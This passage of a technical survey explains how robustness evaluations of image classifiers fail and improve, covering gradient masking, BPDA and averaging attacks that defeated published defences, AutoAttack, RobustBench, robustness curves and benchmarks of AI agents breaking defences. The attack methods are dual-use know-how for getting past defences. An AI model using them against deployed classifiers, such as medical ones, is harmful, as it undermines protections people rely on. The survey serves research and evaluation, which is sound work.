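Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that an attacker may be unable to change every feature independently. They argue that many features are totals or ratios that an attacker can influence indirectly, and that the test gives a realistic upper bound on what an attacker could do. But the budget excludes some changes that a real attacker could make, such as replacing an insecure form with a secure one, which would switch a yes/no feature completely. The fall in accuracy from 91% to 30% shows that the classifier is sensitive to small numerical changes, but it doesn't measure how many phishing sites could get past the classifier, which could be more or fewer than the fall suggests. The accuracy figure also includes legitimate sites that the attack turned into false alarms, which a phisher has little reason to cause.

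A more realistic test starts with the web page. The tester makes a change that a phisher could make, such as shortening the address or hosting the images on the same site, and recalculates all the features from the altered page. This ensures that counts remain whole numbers and dependent features stay consistent. The tester then opens the page to check that it still imitates the bank and collects passwords. If it does, a "legitimate" verdict counts as an error. The search is slower because each step requires a working page, and the tester can use the gradient only to choose which features to target.

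## When does a failed search show that a model is robust?

An attack may fail to find an adversarial example because it is too weak. One common cause is gradient masking, where a model's gradients give the attack no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist nearby. An early case was defensive distillation, which enlarged a network's scores until the gradient of the loss nearly vanished.

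*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers argued that these defences withstood white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, while keeping to the budget and attacker knowledge that each defence's paper had assumed.

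### How an approximate gradient gets past rounding

Several defences alter the image before classifying it, to try to remove the perturbation. The simplest of these defences rounds each colour value to one of a few allowed levels. But rounding also makes the gradient useless. A slight change to a colour value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative of the rounded value is zero. The backward pass multiplies the classifier's gradient by that zero, so PGD leaves the image unchanged.

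Suppose the two-value classifier from earlier sections, which returns class 1 when 2a − b is positive, first rounds both values to the nearest 0.1 as a defence. The input (0.3, 0.4) has a score of 0.2, and slight changes to a or b do not change it, so both gradient entries are zero. PGD with a budget of 0.1 and no random start therefore does not move, and a tester might wrongly report that the input is robust. Lowering a to just under 0.25 makes it round to 0.2, which brings the score to 0 and changes the label to class 2. The minimum distance is about 0.05, compared with 0.067 without rounding, so rounding has made this input slightly easier to attack.

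Athalye and colleagues solve the problem by using the real computation to get the model's answer and a smooth stand-in to get the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Let g be the rounding step and f the classifier that follows it. Since g(x) is close to x, the attack pretends during the backward pass that g leaves its input alone:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

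In the example, this gives (2, −1), the gradient of the score without rounding. With steps of 0.03, the search first moves to (0.27, 0.43), which still rounds to (0.3, 0.4). The second step reaches (0.24, 0.46), which rounds to (0.2, 0.5). The score there is −0.1, so the label changes.

The forward pass has to keep the real rounding, and only the backward pass can use a stand-in. When Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in for both, the attack became many times weaker or failed. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the search often needs more steps than usual.

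Chuan Guo and colleagues tested rounding, JPEG compression and three other image transformations as defences on ImageNet photographs. The best defence kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack in their study. Athalye and colleagues defeated rounding and JPEG compression with BPDA and used related methods against the rest. They reduced accuracy under the best defence to 0% with the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered.

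Thermometer encoding, another of the nine defences, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with a smooth ramp in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The encoded model did worse because it had been trained only against a weaker attack.

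*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found the same weakness in JPEG compression, which it tested as a protection for AI agents that view web-shop pages. Accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression, but fell to 8.3% when the attack used BPDA to approximate gradients through it. The test covered only 60 pages, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

### Random transformations and very long computations

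Some defences transform each image at random. Xie and colleagues, for example, resized each photograph to a random size and added a border of random width before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation, a standard remedy, averages the gradient over n draws at every step of the search:

(1/n) Σ ∇f(t(i)(x)),

where t(i) is the transformation in the i-th draw. Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack on the full range of transformations as computationally impossible, and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they ran. Averaging brought it down to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

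PixelDefend uses an image-generating network to rebuild each picture before classification. The rebuilding takes so many operations that the gradient nearly vanishes during backpropagation, and the designers therefore ruled out an attack through the whole system. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. An attack using BPDA, which does not need the gradient of the rebuilding step, reduced accuracy to 9%.

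### Thirteen more defences in 2020

By 2020, nearly all designers of new defences ran adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless got past thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, and they needed no new techniques to do it. Three of their results on CIFAR-10 were:

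| Defence | L-infinity budget | Reported robust accuracy | After a better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |

The k-Winners defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. This is meant to make the gradient useless to an attacker. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the scores jump, and the gradient describes only the small flat stretch between two jumps. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope over a wider area from 20,000 random perturbations of the image, and followed that instead.

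The error-correcting defence combines many two-way classifiers. Its code applied exponentials and logarithms that should have cancelled out but lost numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues removed these redundant operations and switched to the difference-of-scores loss, which cut accuracy under attack to below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they then targeted each wrong class in turn from five random starting points.

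Ensemble diversity trains several networks to differ in how they score the wrong classes, and nothing in its design masks gradients. The original tests had simply stopped too early, after ten steps of a tenth of the budget each. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
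| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack that starts from a distant misclassified image | 5% |
| Repeats of the second attack on the remaining images | 0% |

An adaptive attack can also fail because it is poorly suited to the defence. Mixup inference, another of the thirteen defences, blends each image with randomly chosen others before classifying it. Its designers ran several separate attacks and averaged the resulting perturbations, which left accuracy at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the random blends within each step of the attack, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The same model's accuracy was 42.5% without the defence, so blending added only 1.4 percentage points.

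Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both studies, was concerned that the new defences failed in basically the same way as the old ones (*Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini, 2020). Carlini was most worried that the papers had all argued at length, and wrongly, that their results did not come from masked gradients. Carlini pointed to a shortage of qualified reviewers, with 50 to 100 defences submitted to each major conference, and to poor incentives, since researchers who break their own defence after six months of work have a negative result that they probably can't publish.

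### Signs that the search has failed

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspicious, because a white-box attack that works properly should not produce them:

- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack. The longer search can correct its direction as it goes, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck, or its steps are too short, as in the phishing test by Rajhans and Khawarey.
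- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. An attacker with full access can ignore the gradients and run any black-box attack, so the extra access cannot be a disadvantage. Images transferred from another model reduced the thermometer-encoded model's accuracy to 67%, while its designers' own white-box attack left it at 80%.
- An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero. With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with anything at all, including an image that the model is known to put in another class.
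- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every perturbation that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one, and the larger one allows many more.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Random changes are normally far less effective than directed ones. If 100,000 random points include a success and the gradient attack found none, the gradients are misleading.

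The designers of the error-correcting defence overlooked the third sign. They reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square by moving every colour value to exactly 0.5. No classifier can then get more than about 10% right when there are ten equally common classes. They still cited their graph of accuracy against budget as evidence that they had not masked the gradients, because accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew.

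A suspicious result may also come from randomness in the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues found that a few thousand random perturbations brought one digit classifier's accuracy below 50%. That classifier was randomized and misclassified unmodified images 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could get an error just by submitting the same image repeatedly.

Passing all five checks does not prove that a model is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object that researchers had begun to treat the checks as sufficient, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022). They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the checks miss some cases of gradient masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a longer checklist drawn from actual failures, describes its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient". Masking can also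 appear by accident. According to a review in *Auto-ART* (2026), even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and other settings.

Testers can check the search itself for problems, as well as its results. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) offer six indicators that a program can compute during an attack, and a fix for each type of failure. They used these indicators and fixes to correct evaluations of more than 15 models in three application areas.

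Durgule tested whether measurements taken during a PGD search can indicate how robust a model is. The study used one small network design to classify pictures of clothing, trained either normally or on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.1 or 0.2. For 3,000 correctly classified images per model, it recorded the loss at every step, how closely each gradient agreed with the previous one, and the step at which the label first changed. The loss curves and gradient agreement looked similar for adversarially trained models with quite different robust accuracies. The number of steps before failure separated the models better, as expected, because it records the failures directly. A smooth, steadily rising loss therefore shows that the search is making progress, but is a poor guide to how robust the model is. The study included no defences designed to mask gradients, so it does not show whether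 these curves could be used to detect one.

A failed search is the most convincing evidence of robustness when determined efforts to improve the search no longer help. Tramèr and colleagues increased their attack on one defence to 200 steps and ten random starts, and stopped when this lowered its accuracy by only one more percentage point. The defence was also simple and gave no reason to suspect masking. They still acknowledged that their estimate rested on experiments, not a proof.

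### AutoAttack

Building a good adaptive attack takes skill and time, so Croce and Hein put together a standard test that needs no tuning. AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, untargeted.
2. Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, targeted in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB (fast adaptive boundary), a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, targeted at the same nine classes.
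4. Square Attack, which uses the model's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

The white-box attacks take 100 steps per run. Auto-PGD sets its step size automatically, and the second loss still works when a model's scores are very large. The other two attacks are included because many earlier evaluations had used only PGD or close variants of it, which tend to fail on the same models.

AutoAttack counts an image as a failure for the model if any of its four attacks succeeds. This matters even when the attacks have similar success rates. If one attack fools the model on images 1 to 60 out of 100 and another fools it on images 41 to 100, each attack alone leaves 40% accuracy, but together they reduce it to 0%.

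Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that behave the same way every time. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the exception differed by only 0.03 points. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. Four of the CIFAR-10 models show why a single attack is not enough. They are the original adversarially trained model by Madry and colleagues, two defences by Pang and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues, and k-Winners. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent, at a budget of about 8/255:

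| Model | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Pang | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-Winners | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The three white-box attacks give similar results on the Madry model, and the black-box attack finds fewer adversarial examples, as one would expect without gradient masking. On k-Winners, the black-box attack finds more adversarial examples than any of the white-box attacks. FAB finds none, since the model's accuracy under FAB is 79.28%, the same as its clean accuracy.

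AutoAttack is still in common use. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used it on 1,024 images per model and attributed its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

### What AutoAttack misses

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as the minimum test for a new defence. On k-Winners, AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy, but the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for the same type of defence left 0.16%. To allow for such cases, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists each model's best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

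AutoAttack also tests only the kind of perturbation the tester specifies. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, slightly transformed the perturbation from the fast gradient sign method before adding it to the image. Models that had withstood AutoAttack failed against this much simpler attack.

The meaning of this result depends on the size of the transformed perturbation. If it stays within AutoAttack's budget, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples it should have found, and the score it reported was too high. If it exceeds that budget, the score may be correct, but the model's robustness does not extend to a slightly different attacker. Amerehi and Healy favour the second explanation, since they conclude that defences may generalise poorly beyond their assumed threat models, and they add that narrow tests can give inflated scores.

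### Whether AI agents can do the testing

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own analysis. Researchers can now test this claim using language models that write and run code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which an AI agent has to break published defences without human help.

They started with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years and used automatic filters to find 1,652 that might describe defences. They then checked these by hand and kept 211 clearly relevant and varied papers with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after hours of work. The final collection has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 versions rewritten as easy-to-analyse exercises for a Google self-study course.

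The agent gets the defence's code, a working version of the model, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered copies within the budget. Carlini and colleagues counted a defence as broken if its accuracy fell below half of its clean accuracy. They had the agent work in four stages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defences in the first version of the study, got this far:

| Stage | Real defences completed, out of 51 |
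|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make it give gradients | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a many-step attack | 11 |

An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence works, because many of the failures had little to do with the defence's strength. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Other attacks failed because of gradient masking. In one case, the agent made up a gradient that was just the sum of the pixel values. When the gradients existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found a fix.

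The results improved in the final version of the study, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), where the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercise defences and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke only slightly more exercise defences than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (79% against 75%) but more than twice as many real ones (30% against 13%), so success on tidy code is a poor predictor of success on actual research code.

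These figures describe models from 2025 or earlier. The public log of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current agents would probably do considerably better, as work on language models suggests. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed, tested and revised attack algorithms, and produced some that beat all of the more than 30 existing methods in the comparison. *Claudini* argues that designers of defences should treat this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for their tests.

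Agents can already carry out a test that someone else has specified. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) had three language models audit six medical classifiers. Three classifiers used measurements from breast tumours and three used records of intensive-care patients, with different levels of protection within each group. Each language model attempted each audit three times, for 54 runs in all.

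The agent received a trained classifier, patient data and written instructions with pseudocode, but no working code. It had at most 40 turns to program four measurements and combine them into a single security score. Two measurements altered the inputs. One was a one-step gradient attack, and the other counted how many small steps it took to move a patient's data across the decision boundary. The other two measured whether the classifier revealed which patients were in its training data and whether its stated probabilities matched actual outcomes.

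| Language model | Successful runs, out of 18 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | $27 |

GPT-4o failed because it stopped before it had written the report, submitted an empty file, or made an arithmetic mistake when combining the four results. Each successful audit by the other two models cost less than a dollar, so a hospital could afford to repeat the test every time it updated a classifier.

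A run in this study counts as successful if the agent followed the instructions and got close to a reference score. The agents did not have to decide whether the specified attacks were strong enough. The gradient attack takes a single step, and the agent has to approximate the real classifier's gradients with those of a substitute model. If the substitute is a poor match, the attack will fail and the classifier will look more robust than it is. An agent that reproduced this inflated score exactly would still get full marks.

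## How are single failures turned into a robustness score?

An attack on 1,000 images produces 1,000 results. Testers usually summarize these as robust accuracy at one budget. A single figure makes models easy to rank, but the ranking can change at a different budget.

### The robustness curve

A robustness curve gives the robust accuracy at every budget. If d(i) is the minimum distance of image i and N is the number of images, the curve is

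ρ(ε) = (number of images with d(i) > ε) / N.

An image that the model gets wrong without any change has a minimum distance of zero, so the curve starts at the clean accuracy. It drops by 1/N each time the budget reaches another image's minimum distance. Suppose a tester measures these distances for five images on two models, in units of 1/255:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
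|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Model B | 3 | 4 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

At a budget of 8, model A fails only on image 1 and scores 80%, while model B fails on two images and scores 60%. At a budget of 12, A scores 0% and B still scores 60%. A tester could make either model look better by reporting only one of these budgets.

The same thing happens with real models. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked five small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD. Their error rates correspond to these robust accuracies:

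| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a budget of 1/255 and second to last at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also prove that a ranking based on any fixed set of budgets can reverse at other budgets. For any two sets that share no budgets, they can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust than the other at every budget in the first set and less robust at every budget in the second.

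Developers can also tune a model to a single budget. Most of model A's distances lie just beyond 8, which could happen if training had pushed its decision boundary barely past that budget. Risse and colleagues found that, on two collections of simple greyscale images, the curves of models trained for a budget of 0.1 changed slope at about 0.1, which could be a sign of the same effect.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of the budget. But when Risse and colleagues checked 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, they found that 12 gave results for only one budget.

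### Sampling error

Test images are a sample of the images a model could be given, so a different sample would give a slightly different score. If a model's robust accuracy is p on N images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), and an approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p. *Safety Game* (2025), a study of language models, uses this method for its accuracy figures. At 70% robust accuracy on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points, and the margin is about 2.8 points either way. With 10,000 images, the margin falls to 0.9 points.

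Comparing two models on the same images needs a different calculation, because both tend to fail on the same difficult ones. McNemar's test, which *Safety Game* also uses, counts only the images where one model succeeds and the other fails. Suppose two models score 72% and 70% on the same 1,000 images. If only the better model succeeds on 30 images and only the other succeeds on 10, the test statistic is (30 − 10)²/(30 + 10) = 10, well above 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the counts are 160 and 140, the statistic is only 1.3, and the same two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

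A larger sample does not correct for a weak attack.

### How RobustBench ranks models

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set out the rules of the public leaderboard of that name. It uses fixed budgets: 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. The rules exclude three kinds of model:

- models whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that round their inputs;
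- models that make random choices when they classify an image;
- models that solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering.

Croce and colleagues excluded these models because no standard test measures their robustness reliably, and they preferred a trustworthy ranking to one open to every defence. Readers therefore cannot use the leaderboard to compare such defences with the rest.

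Developers must publish a paper about their model and share its weights, and the RobustBench team then runs AutoAttack itself. Its four attacks run in sequence, each on the images the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. If Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks, the software warns that the result may be unreliable. The k-Winners defence prompted this warning. Its robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Square Attack ran from 30 random starts instead of one.

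The RobustBench website also invites outsiders to submit better attacks. It ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has produced, according to *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024). For one model in that study, this figure came from a transfer attack because AutoAttack had proved unreliable.

In 2021 the top two CIFAR-10 models had robust accuracies of 66.56% and 65.87%, a difference of 69 images out of 10,000. By McNemar's test, this difference is statistically significant only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 1,240 images. The choice of attack can change a score by much less. The best two attacks on the original adversarially trained model by Madry and colleagues, which many researchers have attacked, differed by 0.03 percentage points, or three images.

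### Building a curve within a limit on computation

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues instead build the curve from several minimum-distance attacks, keeping the smallest perturbation that any of them finds for each image.

Their pool contains seven types of attack, including FMN and APGDmin. Each run can use up to 1,000 forward and backward passes, which the paper calls queries. Most attacks can also restart from five random points, and all can target each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Running every version would take too long, so an algorithm chooses a selection:

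1. Start with no attacks.
2. For each attack, work out how much closer the ensemble's curve would come to the curve of the full pool if that attack received more passes.
3. Make the change with the largest improvement per added pass.
4. Repeat until the ensemble reaches its limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image.

The 4,000-pass ensemble for L-infinity, for example, gives 800 passes to FMN, 800 to APGDmin with the cross-entropy loss and 2,400 to APGDmin with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss. The larger ensembles contain the smaller ones, so a tester can start with the smallest and extend the run if the result is unclear.

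Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. The table compares the 12,000-pass ensembles with AutoAttack on these 13 models. The last two columns use AutoAttack's usual budget for each norm.

| Norm | Models where the ensemble did at least as well, whole curve | Same, at the customary budget | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
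|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The better attack is the one that gives the lower robust accuracy. The clearest gain is in L2, where even the 4,000-pass ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at the customary budget on all 13 models, although AutoAttack used up to 7,006 passes. In L-infinity, AutoAttack is still slightly better at the customary budget, using at most 6,691 passes.

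The whole-curve comparison may slightly favour the ensembles. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below these lines, the comparison understates AutoAttack's strength.

### Ranking defences without choosing a budget

Scionis and colleagues also propose a score for defences, the Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they take the largest minimum distance that any model in the comparison achieved. These distances describe an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. A defence's index is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under the imaginary model's curve.

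The area under a robustness curve equals the average minimum distance, so the index is a ratio of two averages. In the five-image example, the average is 8.6 for model A and 10.4 for model B. The best distances for the five images are 5, 9, 14, 15 and 16, which average 11.8. A's index is therefore 8.6/11.8, or 73%, and B's is 10.4/11.8, or 88%.

On CIFAR-10 with L-infinity changes, a model by Gowal and colleagues had the highest index, 87.7%, ahead of one by Cui and colleagues at 83.8%. At the usual budget of 8/255, the Cui model had the higher robust accuracy, 67.9% compared with 66.7%. That gap is small for a test on 1,000 images, but the index suggests that the Gowal model is more robust to larger changes.

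Changing the norm has a greater effect. The Gowal model, trained against L-infinity changes, ranked first of 20 models in that norm but 16th in L2. A model trained against L1 changes ranked in the top three in L0, L1 and L2 but 16th in L-infinity.

Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by AutoAttack's results at ten budgets. In L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. In L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of this movement probably matters little in practice. At very small budgets the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy, and at very large ones almost every model fails, so a few images can decide the order. In L-infinity, the researchers saw only one pair of models change places above the customary budget, so most of the reordering in that norm must happen below it.

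The index doesn't require choosing a budget, but it weights every distance equally, including changes so large that people might no longer give the image its original label. A defence's index can also fall when a more robust model is added to the comparison. Because the pool contains only gradient-based white-box attacks, a model that masks its gradients could get an undeservedly high score.

The ensembles can still save work when a developer compares a new defence with an established one. If the new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below the old model's curve after 12,000, the developer can stop, because more passes can only lower the new curve. The new model would score worse at 12,000 passes, but it may not be less robust, because a better attack might still lower the old model's curve.

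### What an average hides

Robust accuracy measures how often a model fails under attack, without identifying the images it fails on. Croce and colleagues broke down the results of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models by class and found large differences. Robust accuracy was especially low for deer under L-infinity attacks, though not under L2 attacks. Models with higher robust accuracy generally had smaller differences between classes, but some training methods widened them. A model could therefore rank well while offering little protection for one class.

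Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, tried to expose a model's weakest points by planting probes in its training data. They took 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and gave each a wrong label, leaving the picture unchanged. The wrong label was the runner-up class, the one that an earlier model had scored highest after the correct class. To choose the images, they calculated

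m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁,

where m(x) is the correct class's lead over the runner-up. This is a linear estimate of the lead that would remain after the most damaging L-infinity change within the budget. Images with the lowest values should be the easiest to attack.

Jung and Szyller then used adversarial training to train a new model on the altered data. It learned the wrong label for 67.40% of the probes, or 337 images. They ran a 20-step PGD attack on each of these images to find a change of up to 8/255 that would make the model predict the true label. The attack succeeded on 91.10% of them. An ordinary attack with the same limit succeeded on only 36.82% of correctly classified test images. They conclude that the probes expose failures that standard testing largely misses.

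The two percentages measure different things, however, because the ordinary attack turns a right answer into a wrong one and the probe attack turns a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose the model has learned to call one cat photograph "dog". The picture still has all the features of a cat, and the model has been trained on thousands of other such pictures labelled "cat". A small change may therefore switch its answer to "cat", even if the model resists attacks on cats that it labels correctly.

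Jung and Szyller's own control experiment supports this explanation. They matched each probe with an unaltered training image of the same true class and a similar score on the formula above. The model labelled 119 of these 500 images as the runner-up class without any planted label, and the attack corrected nearly all of them. Probes chosen at random, in separately trained models, also had high correction rates:

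| Wrong answers under attack | Images | Returned to true label | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted probes | 337 | 91.10% | 3.87/255 |
| Matched images with their true labels | 119 | 99.16% | 2.82/255 |
| Random images, runner-up label | 67 | 85.07% | 3.44/255 |
| Random images, random wrong label | 15 | 80.00% | 3.92/255 |

So ordinary mistakes were even easier to reverse than planted ones. The high rate seems typical of wrong answers in general, so the gap between 91.10% and 36.82% is not evidence that standard tests overstate robustness. A fairer comparison would attack correctly classified images chosen by the same formula.

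The recovery rate varied little across three training runs, from 88% to 91%, and it differs between defences with similar robust accuracy. Under TRADES, another form of adversarial training, the attack reversed only 64.29% of the learned probes, although robust accuracy was within two points of the other model's. But this could reflect how firmly each model learned the wrong labels, since the TRADES model learned 98% of them. In another experiment, when Jung and Szyller put ten copies of each probe in the training data instead of one, the share of probes learned rose from 25.0% to 60.2% and the recovery rate fell from 65.60% to 35.88%, while robust accuracy fell by only two points.

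The method also requires training a new model with the probes in it, so it tests a training procedure rather than a model already in use. In the main experiment, the model trained with probes had a clean accuracy of 81.16%, compared with 84.22% for the model trained without them.

### Worst case or random noise

A robustness test with an attack checks whether someone looking for an error could find one. An engineer worried about electronic noise in a camera needs to know how often a random disturbance causes an error. Probabilistic robustness measures this. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines it as the probability that a random perturbation does not change the label, and credits the approach to 2018 work by Webb and colleagues.

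Worst-case and probabilistic robustness scores can differ widely, as the noise trials by Sutton and colleagues showed. If one random perturbation in a million changes an image's label, the image's probabilistic robustness is 99.9999%, but the image counts as a complete failure in a worst-case test. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) tested a ResNet50 with up to 700,000 random perturbations per image. These caused errors on far fewer images than attacks did, except at large budgets.

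Rossolini then measured how closely noise has to follow an attack's direction before it causes errors. The method draws random noise z, adds κ times the attack's direction v (a vector of length 1), and rescales the sum to the same size as the attack's perturbation. When κ = 0, the result is pure noise, and as κ grows, it approaches the attack's perturbation. The directional perturbation risk is the share of these perturbations that cause an error.

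As a reference point, Rossolini uses κ = D^(1/4), where D is the number of input values. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph this is about 20. The random part has a typical length of √D, or about 388, so before rescaling the sum has a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 with the attack's direction. It is still mostly noise, with a slight lean towards the attack. For the ResNet50 at a budget of 8/255, averaged over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the results were:

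| Attack | Attack success rate | Errors under slightly directed noise | κ needed for 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| Rossolini's noise-based attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

PGD succeeded on every image, but most directions near the ones it found caused no errors. The one-step attack succeeded less often, but the directions it found led to wider regions of error. Rossolini's attack steers towards such regions by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image at each step. A strong attack such as PGD is suited to testing whether an adversarial example exists, but its success rate poorly predicts how often noise will cause errors.

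Measuring rare failures under noise takes many samples. If 256 random perturbations of an image cause no errors, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If 700,000 perturbations cause no errors, the upper limit falls to about four in a million. Even a rate that low could matter, because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 700,000 in about six and a half hours.

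The model's confidence may help identify images at risk from noise. When Rossolini used weakly directional noise (κ = 5), the model had low confidence in its labels for nearly all the images with high failure rates. At κ = 50, many images labelled with high confidence also had high failure rates.

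## Can it be proved that no small change will alter the answer?

A successful attack gives only an upper limit on an image's minimum distance. To show that the distance is at least a certain size, a tester needs a proof that no smaller change will alter the classifier's answer. Researchers call such a proof a certificate, and the distance it covers is the certified radius. If an attack succeeds with a change of 0.030 and a proof shows that no change up to 0.022 can succeed, the minimum distance is between 0.022 and 0.030.

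Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within the budget alters the label. It therefore cannot exceed true robust accuracy, which in turn cannot exceed accuracy under attack (*LiST*, 2026).

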